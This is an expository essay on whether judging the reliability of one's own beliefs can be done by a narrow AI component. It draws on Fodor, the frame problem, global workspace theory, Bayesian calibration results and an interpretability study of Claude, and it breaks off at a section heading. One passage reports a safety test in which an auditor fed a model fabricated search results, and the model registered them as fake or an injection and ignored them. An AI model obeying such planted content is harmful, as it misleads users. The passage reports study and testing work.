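# Metacognition and general AI: can judging the reliability of one's own beliefs be done by a narrow module?

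## The question and the argument behind it

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition. A student uses it when she suspects that she will have forgotten a chapter by Friday, and a doctor uses it when she trusts her ability to identify rashes more than her ability to identify heart murmurs. Psychologists began to study it experimentally in the 1960s, when Josef Hart tested whether people who could not recall an answer could still tell if they knew it. The psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s, according to the entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

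One way to build a general AI (a system that can reason competently about any subject) is to assemble it from parts that each do one kind of job. Such a system will need some way to tell which of its own conclusions to trust, which raises the question of whether a single part can do that job too. There is an argument that it cannot, because judging whether a belief is reliable may draw on anything one happens to know. If the argument is sound, self-assessment is a bottleneck, meaning that improving the system's other capacities yields little until self-assessment improves as well.

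### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter on how people manage their own learning, gives the standard picture of metacognition. It splits mental processes into two levels. The object level does the remembering and problem-solving. The meta-level holds a model of what the object level is doing, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. The chapter compares this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as the listening and control as the speaking. Control yields no information about how things are going at the object level, so a system that controls itself also needs monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, but it then changes nothing at the object level.

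For a reasoner with beliefs, monitoring means estimating how likely its own belief, answer or method is to be right. Control means using that estimate to decide whether to answer, check, retry, ask someone or stop. Both differ from first-order judgements, which are about the world. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is a first-order judgement, while "I am probably right about Canberra" is the output of monitoring.

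An experiment that Nelson and Narens describe shows how the two halves depend on each other. College students studied a list at their own pace, with instructions to keep going on each item until they were sure of getting everything right on a later test. They went on to recall 49% of it. The decision to stop was control, and it was a sensible decision given what the students believed about their memories. The belief was wrong. (Motivation may have played some part too, which Nelson and Narens leave for further research.)

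Such an estimate can be good in two ways, and it can be good in one without the other. Take confidence to be the probability that a system gives to its own belief or answer being right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that claims held at 70% turn out true 70% of the time. Resolution is how far confidence separates the cases where the system is right from those where it is wrong. A quiz player who knows that she usually gets six answers in ten, and so reports 60% on every question, has perfect calibration but no resolution, and her team can't tell which answers to reconsider. Her neighbour reports 99% whenever he is right and 90% whenever he is wrong. His calibration is terrible, since wrong answers should not come with 90% confidence, but anyone who knows his habits can pick out every mistake. A formula separates the two qualities exactly, and this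 distinction matters most for the view that a small separate monitor is enough. The students' 49% is a sign of bad calibration, but their resolution is unknown, because they may still have known which items were shaky.

AI researchers have adopted the two-level picture unevenly. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, a survey of the field, Shakarian (2026) finds that the largest advances are in detecting errors and that there is very little work on control. In error detection, one model typically does a task and a second flags outputs that look wrong. The second model is a monitor, a component whose task is to estimate the reliability of another component's output. The argument about narrow parts is also about monitoring, and control matters mainly as a use for the estimate.

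### A recalled thermometer

A parent takes her child's temperature, and the thermometer shows a fever. She concludes that he is ill. That evening she reads that the manufacturer has recalled a batch of thermometers for reading too high, and the batch number on her box matches. She now has less reason to think he had a fever, although she has made no new observation of him.

To get from the news item to the lower probability, she had to remember that her belief rested on that thermometer and see that a notice about a factory bore on a matter of health. A component built to detect fevers would take in only temperature and perhaps pulse and skin colour, so it could not use the notice and would go on reporting a fever. Its designers could add a feed of product recalls, but that would not help if the child's brother later confessed to holding the thermometer against a mug of tea. To keep the component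 narrow, they would have to specify in advance every sort of information that could undermine its readings, and it is hard to see how anyone could complete that list.

The case is limited because the parent learned a fact about a thermometer, and she may not have been thinking about her own mind at all. In a variant, she remembers that she read the display at four in the morning, half asleep and without her glasses. This is closer to what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned rather than about the subject of the reasoning. One point of disagreement between the positions is whether the two versions differ in any way that matters.

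### Two senses of "module"

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a narrow part, and here the literature uses one word for two things.

The strict sense goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine typical features of a module, among them speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), informational encapsulation is more or less essential among the nine and helps to explain several of the others. A system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing its inputs, it can draw only on those inputs and its own private store of information. Fodor's example is the part of the mind that works out the structure of a heard sentence, which can use only the sounds and the grammar of the language. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer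 illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because that knowledge does not reach the visual system.

In the loose sense, a module is any component with its own function. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), defend this usage on evolutionary grounds and complain that critics keep attacking it as if it meant Fodor's stricter sense. They also draw on a distinction between the information a mechanism can access and the information it can process. A mechanism that judges how often things happen might have access to records throughout the mind but use only those stored as frequencies. Its narrow function makes it a module in the loose sense, but with such wide access it need not be one in the strict sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers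 counts a system as encapsulated in a weak, "wide-scope" way if it can draw on some outside information but not all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a system is unencapsulated by Fodor's standard.

Two recent proposals show how the word "module" can cause confusion. Both extend the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus sketch of the parts that a humanlike mind needs, and they share several authors. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) adds a module for metacognitive assessment. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) rejects the design in which specialised modules oversee ordinary thought. It adds no new module, and has the system reason about itself with the same memories and step-by-step process that it uses for everything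 else. Laird and colleagues call the earlier idea compatible with their own, even though, read strictly, one proposal has a metacognition module and the other rules it out. They are right, because the 2024 module has its own function but is connected to all the rest of the system.

Here, "narrow component" means an AI system, or part of one, built for one kind of task and with access only to the information that task normally needs. This is close to the strict sense. The component is narrow because its access to information is limited, as well as its purpose.

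### The argument in four premises

1. A general reasoner must judge how likely a claim is given everything else it knows.
2. This requires assessing how reliable its own beliefs are, and its ways of forming them.
3. That assessment may need any piece of its knowledge.
4. A narrow component can use only restricted information.

So no narrow component can make the assessment, and a system built only of narrow components lacks it.

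No single text sets out the argument, which is reconstructed here from Fodor's work and a series of forum debates about general intelligence. Fodor argued that encapsulated systems cannot be what forms beliefs, because anything one knows may bear on anything else. The argument above extends this reasoning to the assessment of beliefs. In one of the forum debates, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the opening post grants that one might build a good generalist by networking specialists together, but asks whether very different specialists can be networked at all. A commenter answers that an optimal method for combining expert predictions already exists. The reply is that the difficulty was never in combining experts in the same area, but in getting systems as different as a social bot and a stock-market predictor to communicate. Someone then suggests that each specialist could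 report more uncertainty the further a question lies from its own area, which would give every part a little self-monitoring. Another comment gives the example of planning a voyage like Columbus's, where time spent courting royal money competes with time spent inspecting the ships, and something has to "meld and balance" what the specialists report. Nobody in the thread assembles these remarks into the four premises. The claim that metacognition is a bottleneck appears separately in a later post, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, which proposes that such skills are a major part of what separates large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, from human-level competence.

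Premise 3 requires only that any piece of knowledge might turn out to matter, not that the reasoner go through all of it every time. The design of Laird and colleagues fits this reading. Their system reasons only with what it has brought into its short-term working memory, which they accept "sacrifices omniscient metareasoning", but it can still retrieve a fact or a past episode on any subject when something prompts it. A component that is narrow in the sense of premise 4 doesn't have access to knowledge on every subject.

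Premise 4 is true by definition for narrow components but false for many modules in the loose sense, so the argument does not rule out a monitor with one job and access to everything. It is less clear how much such a monitor would help the builders, because one that can recognise the relevance of a factory recall, or of a brother with a mug of tea, already has much of the general ability they were hoping to assemble from simpler parts. It would still have some value as a separate part, because engineers could train and test it by itself.

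The phrase "cannot make the assessment" is also imprecise. Premises 3 and 4 imply only that a narrow component will fail in some cases, namely those where it lacks access to the decisive information. They don't establish how common those cases are, and a monitor that missed only recalled thermometers would still be very good.

### Where the positions divide

One position is that the whole argument is correct. On this view, adding more or better narrow parts cannot reduce the gap, even in principle, and a general AI needs at least one process with unrestricted access to what the system knows.

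Those who deny premise 2 think the second level is superfluous. If the parent's probability of a fever takes account of everything she knows, it already takes account of the recall, the hour and the missing glasses. Her eyes at four in the morning are one more instrument with a known tendency to err, so no component has a further task of self-assessment to fail at. If they are right, metacognition is not the special obstacle, but premise 1 still requires judging a claim against everything known, and a narrow component is no better placed to do that.

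People who think that monitoring relies on signals that take little computation dispute premise 3. *The Metacognitive Loop*, a paper on building robust AI systems, describes a human capacity for noticing that an expectation has failed, weighing the possible responses and carrying one out. According to the paper, this capacity is "largely domain-independent" and needs only modest background knowledge and computation. The essay *How does metacognition work?* defends a similar idea: a thinker who feels that she knows a name can use cues and rules of thumb to predict whether she will retrieve it, without access to the content of the memory. One such cue is how quickly and easily an answer comes. Ease often goes with being right, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in hurried reasoning it produces an illusion of correctness. It would not have helped the parent either,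 since the display was as easy to read before the recall as after it. The encyclopedia entry also describes a second kind of monitoring, which draws on beliefs about one's own abilities and lets people use background knowledge to overrule a feeling. So the dispute over premise 3 is partly about how far monitoring depends on the simpler signals, which experiments can address.

The last position accepts all four premises but rejects the final step, from "no component" to "no system", because a whole can have abilities that none of its parts has. A bank can work out what it owes even though no branch holds every account. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives the best-known account of general intelligence along these lines. It describes a growing collection of AI services, including one that develops new services. If the recall notice reaches one service and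 the thermometer reading reaches another, the system gets the right answer as long as something connects the two. Defenders of the argument will ask what connects them and whether it is narrow.

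## The view that no narrow component can judge a belief against everything known

People who accept the whole argument build on an older claim about evidence. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) attacked the idea that one can translate each meaningful statement, on its own, into statements about immediate experience. If that were right, each belief would have its own set of observations that could confirm or refute it. Quine held instead that observations test our beliefs about the world as a group. When an observation contradicts what someone expected, she has to change some belief, but the observation doesn't determine which one.

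Two cases from astronomy illustrate his point. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so they supposed another unknown planet, but nobody ever found it, and physicists eventually had to replace Newton's theory with Einstein's. Astronomers could not tell from the two anomalies alone that one required a new planet and the other a new theory of gravity.

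### From evidence to the mind

Fodor carried this point over into psychology. In *The Modularity of Mind* he argued that people form beliefs in roughly the way that scientists confirm hypotheses, and that confirmation has two properties. It is isotropic, which means that any fact may turn out to bear on any other. Botany constrains astronomy, in his example, if only someone can think of the connection. (Someone since has. A jump in the radioactive carbon in tree rings from the years 774 and 775 is evidence of an enormous burst of particles, probably from the Sun.)

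Fodor also called confirmation Quinean, meaning that the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity. Positing one unseen planet to explain an anomaly adds little to what astronomers believe, but positing a separate planet for every anomaly would make their beliefs suspiciously complicated. An astronomer can't tell which of these she is doing by considering one planet alone.

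An encapsulated system isn't isotropic, because there are facts it can't take into account, and it isn't Quinean, because it can't access the whole belief system. Fodor concluded that the systems that form beliefs, which he called central systems, are not modules. He didn't regard encapsulation as a flaw in modules. The philosopher John Collins points out that modules are fast because their computations are restricted to a private database.

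### The frame problem

Fodor thought that a system that can use anything it knows would have trouble finding the part that matters. This is called the frame problem. *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) traces the name to a technical difficulty in early AI. Programmers who described the world in logical formulae had to state both what each action changed and everything it left alone. If a robot painted a chair, the program needed one formula to say that the chair kept its shape, another to say that the neighbour's cat stayed asleep, and so on. Logicians largely solved this in the 1990s, partly with kinds of reasoning in which a program assumes that things stay as they are unless it meets an exception. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes that moving an object doesn't ordinarily change its colour, but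 moving it into a pot of paint does.

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for something wider. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch an object on a wagon from a room with a time bomb in it. The first version has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but it pulls the wagon out without inferring that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second version that works out every consequence of its actions. It has just proved that the walls won't change colour, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb goes off. The third version is meant to consider only the relevant consequences, but it blows up too, because it finds them by going through the irrelevant ones and listing each as something to ignore. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking.

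Fodor argued that assuming things stay as they are does not solve the wider problem. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Whenever he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a machine that tracked fridgeons would have to revise its beliefs about everything. Nobody would build such a machine, but only because people already know which facts are worth tracking, and programmers were trying to give machines that knowledge.

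Fodor's later book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) raised a second difficulty. *Yes, it does*, a critique of the book, separates this difficulty from the problem of finding what is relevant. On the classical picture of the mind as a computer, a mental process handles a thought according to its structure, much as a spellchecker handles a word according to its letters. But whether a thought makes one's plans simpler or more complicated depends on the plans. The thought that tomorrow will be windless spoils a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. A process could in principle take in everything a person believes as one giant thought, but Fodor considered this hopeless, because all of one's beliefs are "vastly too large a space to have to search" when deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He concluded that thinking in general is probably not computation,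 and that nobody knows what to try next.

The four-premise argument depends only on the earlier conclusion, that whatever forms beliefs must have access to everything known, and not on this pessimistic one. Someone can accept the earlier conclusion and still expect a computer to form beliefs well, as long as an encapsulated part doesn't do it.

### Does self-monitoring inherit the problem?

Fodor was writing about how people judge claims about the world, while the argument concerns how they judge their own reliability. Even if he is right about claims about the world, the same may not hold for judgments of reliability, unless the second conclusion follows from the first.

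The parent's belief that her son has a fever is right if and only if he has a fever. So, given everything she knows, the probability that her belief is right equals the probability that he has a fever. If any fact may bear on the fever, any fact may bear on whether she is right about it. A similar argument applies to methods. "Readings I take at four in the morning are usually right" is a generalisation about the world, and evidence for or against it can come from anywhere, just as evidence about thermometers can.

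Monitoring also seems Quinean. Suppose a doctor holds ten beliefs about a patient and is more confident in each because they fit together well. She then notices that all ten come from one chart, which may belong to another patient with the same name. Their fit now counts for very little. Each belief looks no worse by itself, so she can see the problem, their common source, only by considering them together.

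Closing the gap this way makes monitoring holistic by equating the ideal estimate of "I am right about the fever" with the ideal estimate of "he has a fever". This is a problem for the argument's defenders because premise 2 then seems to add nothing to premise 1, as its critics say.

The derivation also applies only to the best possible estimate. An insurer who knows just a driver's age and postcode can set premiums that match actual claims, even though the driver's friends have a much better idea of whether he will crash. A monitor with a restricted view can likewise be well calibrated. It loses some resolution, but Fodor's reasoning doesn't imply how much. His holism therefore supports premise 3, but not the stronger claim that a narrow monitor would be poor.

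### Rules of thumb

Many of Fodor's critics deny that people think as holistically as he supposed. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects to the comparison with science. Science is public and social, draws on books and records, and changes over months, years or centuries, whereas a person thinks privately, often with no outside support, in seconds or minutes. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, complains that Fodor measures the individual mind against what the scientific community has achieved over a very long time. He adds that the mind can be a computational system without being built like a Turing machine, the simple step-by-step computer of mathematical theory, so the practical limits of such machines are irrelevant.

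If ordinary thinkers fall well short of the ideal, rules of thumb may be enough to explain what they do achieve. They might consult whatever comes to mind first and stop when an answer seems good enough. The philosopher Richard Samuels makes the related point that a process can be free to consult anything and still require little computation, if it consults very little on any one occasion.

Fodor answered that a thinker has to recognise when a rule of thumb applies, and that this judgement is often as open-ended as the one the rule was meant to replace. The parent's rule of trusting the thermometer is a very good one, but nothing in it indicates that tonight is an exception.

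Carruthers and Pinker seem right about individual performance, since people often miss such connections. But this weakens Fodor's pessimism more than it weakens the case against narrow parts. Samuels's thinker is not encapsulated, because he may consult anything, even though he consults little. The parent may well have thought of the thermometer recall by luck or crude association, but either way she needed access to what she had read about thermometers while thinking about her son's health.

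### Many modules in one mind

Others accept that each module is limited and propose that the mind has very many of them, a view called massive modularity. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that evolution would have produced specialised mechanisms for problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as dealing with cheats. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people choose badly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a certain benefit must meet a certain requirement. Cosmides and Tooby took the difference as a sign of a mechanism for detecting cheats.

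The anthropologist Dan Sperber (*In defense of massive modularity*, 2001) concedes that such proposals are speculative, but he thinks the new arguments in Fodor's 2000 book on the whole favour massive modularity. They might do so because, if unrestricted processes are computationally hopeless and people think anyway, then perhaps the processes behind their thinking are restricted.

Fodor objects that something has to route inputs to each module. A mechanism for detecting cheats works on social exchanges, so some part of the mind must pick these out from everything else. If that part takes in situations of every kind, it is less specialised than the cheat detector, and the mind is not modular all the way through. If it is also specialised, something else must select its inputs. This regress could stop at the eyes and ears only if social exchanges had a distinctive look or sound, and they don't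 seem to.

This objection is especially strong for self-monitoring. Suppose an engineer builds a hundred narrow monitors, including one for thermometer readings and one for arithmetic. When a thermometer recall notice arrives, something has to send it to the thermometer monitor. A part that can do this for any notice and any belief must be able to tell which beliefs each notice affects, and the engineer wanted to avoid building a part with that general ability.

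One modular reply, given in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, is that natural selection produced the inferences that connect input modules to output modules in many species. One of the paper's two examples is dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of where it is by adding up the distances and directions it has travelled. This explanation is plausible for a problem that every generation of ants has had to solve, but less plausible for product recalls. A machine's designers would have to foresee each such connection or find some way for the machine to learn it.

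According to Shanahan and Baars, Sperber posits a module for metarepresentation, which takes other representations as its subject and so can combine knowledge from several domains. Whether such a module would be narrow in the sense of premise 4 depends on how it gets its information. If it can retrieve any belief, it is a module only in the loose sense, and the argument doesn't apply to it. If it can use only the information that reaches it, something else must select that information, and the routing objection applies again.

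### A shared workspace

Shanahan and Baars try to do without a router. They begin by asking why a large store of beliefs should take so much computation to use, and they find that Fodor never gives a worked-out reason. The time a search takes depends on how the information is stored. Searching a million unsorted items can take a million steps, but searching a well-balanced sorted tree of the same size takes about twenty, because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Internet search engines find pages among billions in a fraction of a second. Size alone therefore doesn't make a store of beliefs impractical to search. But a sorted store is most useful to someone who knows what to look up, and the parent had no reason to look up "recalled thermometers".

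Their proposal for dealing with that difficulty comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Baars developed in the 1980s. Many specialist processes work in parallel and compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. The specialists then react, and a new competition begins. No central process has to search for what is relevant, because each specialist checks the broadcasts for material that concerns it. When someone sees an elephant in an inkblot, for instance, a process that constantly monitors for elephant shapes has responded to one, without her having to go through a list of possible shapes.

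Shanahan and Baars draw their evidence from computer models of analogy, which Fodor regarded as the purest case of unencapsulated thought. An analogy-maker has to retrieve a useful comparison from a large memory. In the worst case, a model called ARCS takes a number of steps proportional to n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of statements in the largest. Shanahan and Baars admit that this is worrying, since the frame problem concerns very large n. Another model, MAC/FAC, applies a crude filter to every stored case and then compares the remaining ones carefully. If each stored case has its own matcher, the running time depends on m but not on n. A third model, LISA, retrieves cases in parallel but works out the analogy one step at a time. Shanahan and Baars consider it the closest fit to both a workspace and human behaviour.

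The workspace answers Fodor's version of the routing objection, because the recall notice goes to every specialist and nothing has to choose who receives it. But something still has to decide what gets into the workspace. Shanahan and Baars suggest in a footnote that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. Each narrow part would then do a small amount of self-assessment. If the elephant detector habitually overrates its relevance, the system will keep seeing elephants where there are none, and a simple contest has no means of correcting this. A better contest would discount each specialist's ratings according to how reliable they are on that sort of occasion, but working out the discount again requires monitoring. Designs that combine specialised parts face this problem whether or not they use a workspace.

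### What language models do to Fodor's pessimism

In 2017, the year Fodor died, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard version, the computation at each token can draw on every earlier token in the context, the text the model is processing. It compares the current position with all the earlier ones and draws most on those that match best, by standards learned in training. For a text of n tokens, this takes roughly n²/2 comparisons in each round, which is a lot of computation for long texts but feasible.

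If a prompt contains a temperature reading, a recall notice and twenty pages about something else, this design still allows the notice to affect the answer about the fever. The model is therefore isotropic in Fodor's sense within its context, and it is a computer. That counts heavily against his conclusion that unencapsulated thought is beyond computation.

A defender of Fodor could say that the frame problem remains, now in the form of document retrieval. A model's context holds only a small part of what a company or a hospital knows, and when the records don't all fit, some other process has to choose which to include. A model can also have a notice in its context and fail to use it where it is relevant. These are fair criticisms of the engineering, but people are making measurable progress on both difficulties, whereas Fodor predicted that the frame problem would remain a mystery.

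The most general reasoners built so far are systems in which very little is isolated from the rest, and nobody made them by joining narrow components together. This supports the view that general judgement is not modular, but only weakly, because the success of one open design doesn't show that a well-connected collection of closed modules would fail. Training might also have produced something like modules inside these systems, with a shared channel between them.

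### A workspace inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have looked for such a channel. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from what a model is in a position to say. At each layer of processing a transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. They measured how a small change in that vector would alter what the model goes on to say, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

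J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer and at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average. A matrix of rates of change like this is called a Jacobian, so the researchers named the method the Jacobian lens. Applied to a vector from the middle of the model, it gives a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Typically about 25 of these word-directions are active at once. The researchers call the part of the model's activity that they make up the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the vectors.

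The model uses this small part for much of its reasoning. When it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps of this kind produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in two larger models and 54% in a smaller one.

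A workspace also has to make one piece of information available to many processes. On prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", and each answer changed to suit China. A single representation thus served several different computations. Fodor had doubted that neural networks would help with his problem, partly because he thought they could not carry the same thought from one theory into another. Across sixteen kinds of question, however, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the lens had shown little trace of the original concept.

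The model can do other tasks without the J-space. When researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, it named the language as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it kept writing fluent Spanish and still noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the passage. Deleting the ten strongest J-space directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and for picking answers out of a text hardly changed.

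The model seems to have a shared channel for flexible reasoning and a great deal of routine processing outside it, which fits part of Shanahan and Baars's picture. But Gurnee and colleagues say they found no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. They also say that the model's broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers, without the loops that the theory describes in the brain. Because the model's parts may not be narrow, the result gives little support to the idea that narrow parts can produce general judgement.

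The study's independence is also limited, because Anthropic was examining its own models. It did invite outside comment, including from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the work was still changing, partly in response to their queries.

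A few of the findings concern self-monitoring or something close to it. During a safety test, an auditor gave one model fabricated search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them in its reply, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. The model had in effect marked a source as unreliable, as the parent did with her thermometer, and the mark was in the shared channel where other processes could use it. The lens doesn't show which process put the mark there, so it could have been a specialised detector. The French sentence is evidence in the other direction, because the model detected something wrong without relying on the J-space representation of the language.

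In another experiment, the model had to copy out a sentence without thinking about a given subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Words for failure and the word "damn" appeared near the top of the lens's list in more than 80% of trials after the model had been trained as an assistant, and in 30% or fewer before that training. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. They note that they have not shown that the model's failure to follow the instruction triggers these words, and that the instruction itself might.

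## The view that a good probability already includes the self-assessment

Critics of premise 2 think monitoring is not a further task. Once the parent has worked out how likely it is that her son has a fever, she has nothing left to assess.

This view comes naturally to Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She will spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather. A coherent reasoner's confidence in a claim is the probability she gives it, and she also assigns probabilities to the reliability of her sources, including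 herself.

### The thermometer in numbers

Suppose the parent starts with a probability of 0.2 that her son has a fever. A working thermometer reads high 95% of the time if he has one and 5% of the time if he doesn't. A faulty thermometer reads high half the time in either case, so its readings are worthless. If she is sure that hers works, a high reading gives

P(fever | high) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

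Then she sees the recall notice. Leaving aside what her thermometer showed, she puts the chance that it is faulty at 40%. The probability of a high reading is now 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 with a fever, and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23 without one, so

P(fever | high) = (0.2 × 0.77) / (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.23) = 0.154 / 0.338 ≈ 0.46

Her confidence has dropped from 83% to 46% without her examining her own belief. The same calculation raises the probability that the thermometer is faulty from 40% to 59%, because a faulty thermometer reads high more often than a working one does on a child who is probably well. If she borrows a neighbour's thermometer that certainly works, and it reads normal, the probability of fever falls to 4% and the probability that her own thermometer is faulty rises to 84%. She could even exercise control by using these numbers to decide whether the neighbour's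 thermometer was worth fetching.

The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the 40%. Arriving at that number is the hard part, and premise 1 already demands it.

### When the instrument is oneself

Now suppose the parent has no thermometer. At four in the morning she feels her son's forehead and judges that he has a fever. She is as accurate as a working thermometer when rested, but only as accurate as a faulty one when exhausted. If there is a 40% chance that she was exhausted, the calculation is the same as before and the answer is again 0.46.

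This works well at breakfast if all she remembers is her verdict. "I judged that he was feverish" is then a fact about the previous night, much like a number on a display. But she may also remember the evidence for it, that his forehead was hot and that he had just come out from under a thick blanket. A perfect reasoner would calculate a probability directly from those facts. Her verdict would then add nothing, since it only summarised them, and it would not matter how tired she had been when she reached it.

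Another difference is that a parent who wonders at four in the morning whether she is too tired to think has to use her tired brain to find out, whereas a thermometer plays no part in deciding how far to trust thermometers.

### A forecaster who cannot doubt himself

She might learn how reliable she is from her record. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, examined what a coherent reasoner can learn in this way. He imagined a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day for the next, and always finds out whether it rained before forecasting again. Someone picks out days on which to test him, by any rule that uses only what he knew when he made the forecast. The rule might select every day on which he said about 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. After k days, let p_k be the proportion of the selected days on which it rained, and π_k his average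 forecast for them. Dawid proved that, according to the forecaster's own probabilities, it is certain that

p_k − π_k → 0

as long as the number of selected days keeps growing. A coherent forecaster is therefore sure that he will be calibrated in the long run. The intuition is simple: if he expected rain on 40% of the days he was about to call 30%, he would call them 40%.

Suppose that each day he also names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. By his own probabilities, the results should behave like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds his figure on 80% of days for ten years, he has to attribute this to extraordinary luck. Dawid shows that a forecaster who corrects future forecasts for past bias is being incoherent, even though the correction seems sensible.

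Bayesians do learn from experience. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster assumes that rain has a fixed but unknown frequency and that, given this frequency, each day is independent of the others. After r wet days out of n, he gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), so eight wet days out of ten lead to a forecast of 75%. But suppose the weather comes in spells, with rain on 80% of the days that follow a wet day and 20% of those that follow a dry one. Half of all days are wet, so his forecasts settle near 50% and look well calibrated. On days after rain they are badly wrong, and they will stay wrong because his model gives the existence of spells a probability of zero. A model that allowed for spells would fix this but have other blind spots. This kind of self-assessment covers only the errors that the model allows for, and the designers of the fever detector had the same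 problem with their list of things that could go wrong.

Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. He was attracted to what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that could happen. Miscalibration happens all the time, yet coherence requires the forecaster to give it zero probability. Dawid advised treating one's own probabilities as doctors treat a diagnostic computer system, using it while it seems to work and changing or scrapping it when its record is bad. He thought the dilemma harmless for such systems because nobody regarded them as infallible. But the people who watch the record and decide to scrap the system are outside it. A general AI that had to look after itself would also need to do their job, which looks very much like the assessment in premise 2.

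Other statisticians were less troubled. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, pointed out that a complete set of probabilities already includes a response to every record the forecaster might see, so he has no reason to change it later unless he made a mistake in drawing it up. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) examines how far the certainty of being well calibrated depends on feedback. A quiz player who answers a hundred questions before hearing any results can coherently suspect that she is overconfident, provided she doesn't regard the questions as independent of each other. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as irrelevant to the probability of a particular event and redefines good calibration so that every coherent set of opinions has it. This removes the conflict, but a definition that every coherent forecaster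 satisfies can't help one discover that he has been wrong about the temperature for ten years.

Dawid had left open whether some set of probabilities could correct itself whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can. If a fixed rule produces the forecasts, events could in principle depend on those forecasts. Suppose the chance of rain is x + ½ whenever the forecast x is ½ or less, and 1 − x whenever x is higher. A forecast of 30% then brings an 80% chance of rain, a forecast of 70% brings a 30% chance, and no forecast is ever right. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but share prices and opponents do. A forecaster who chooses partly at random can avoid the problem, which helps the case for a small separate monitor. Oakes's result doesn't favour premise 2, though, because a forecaster and a monitor that adjusts the forecasts by a fixed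 rule together amount to another fixed rule, which can fail in the same way.

### The pilot short of oxygen

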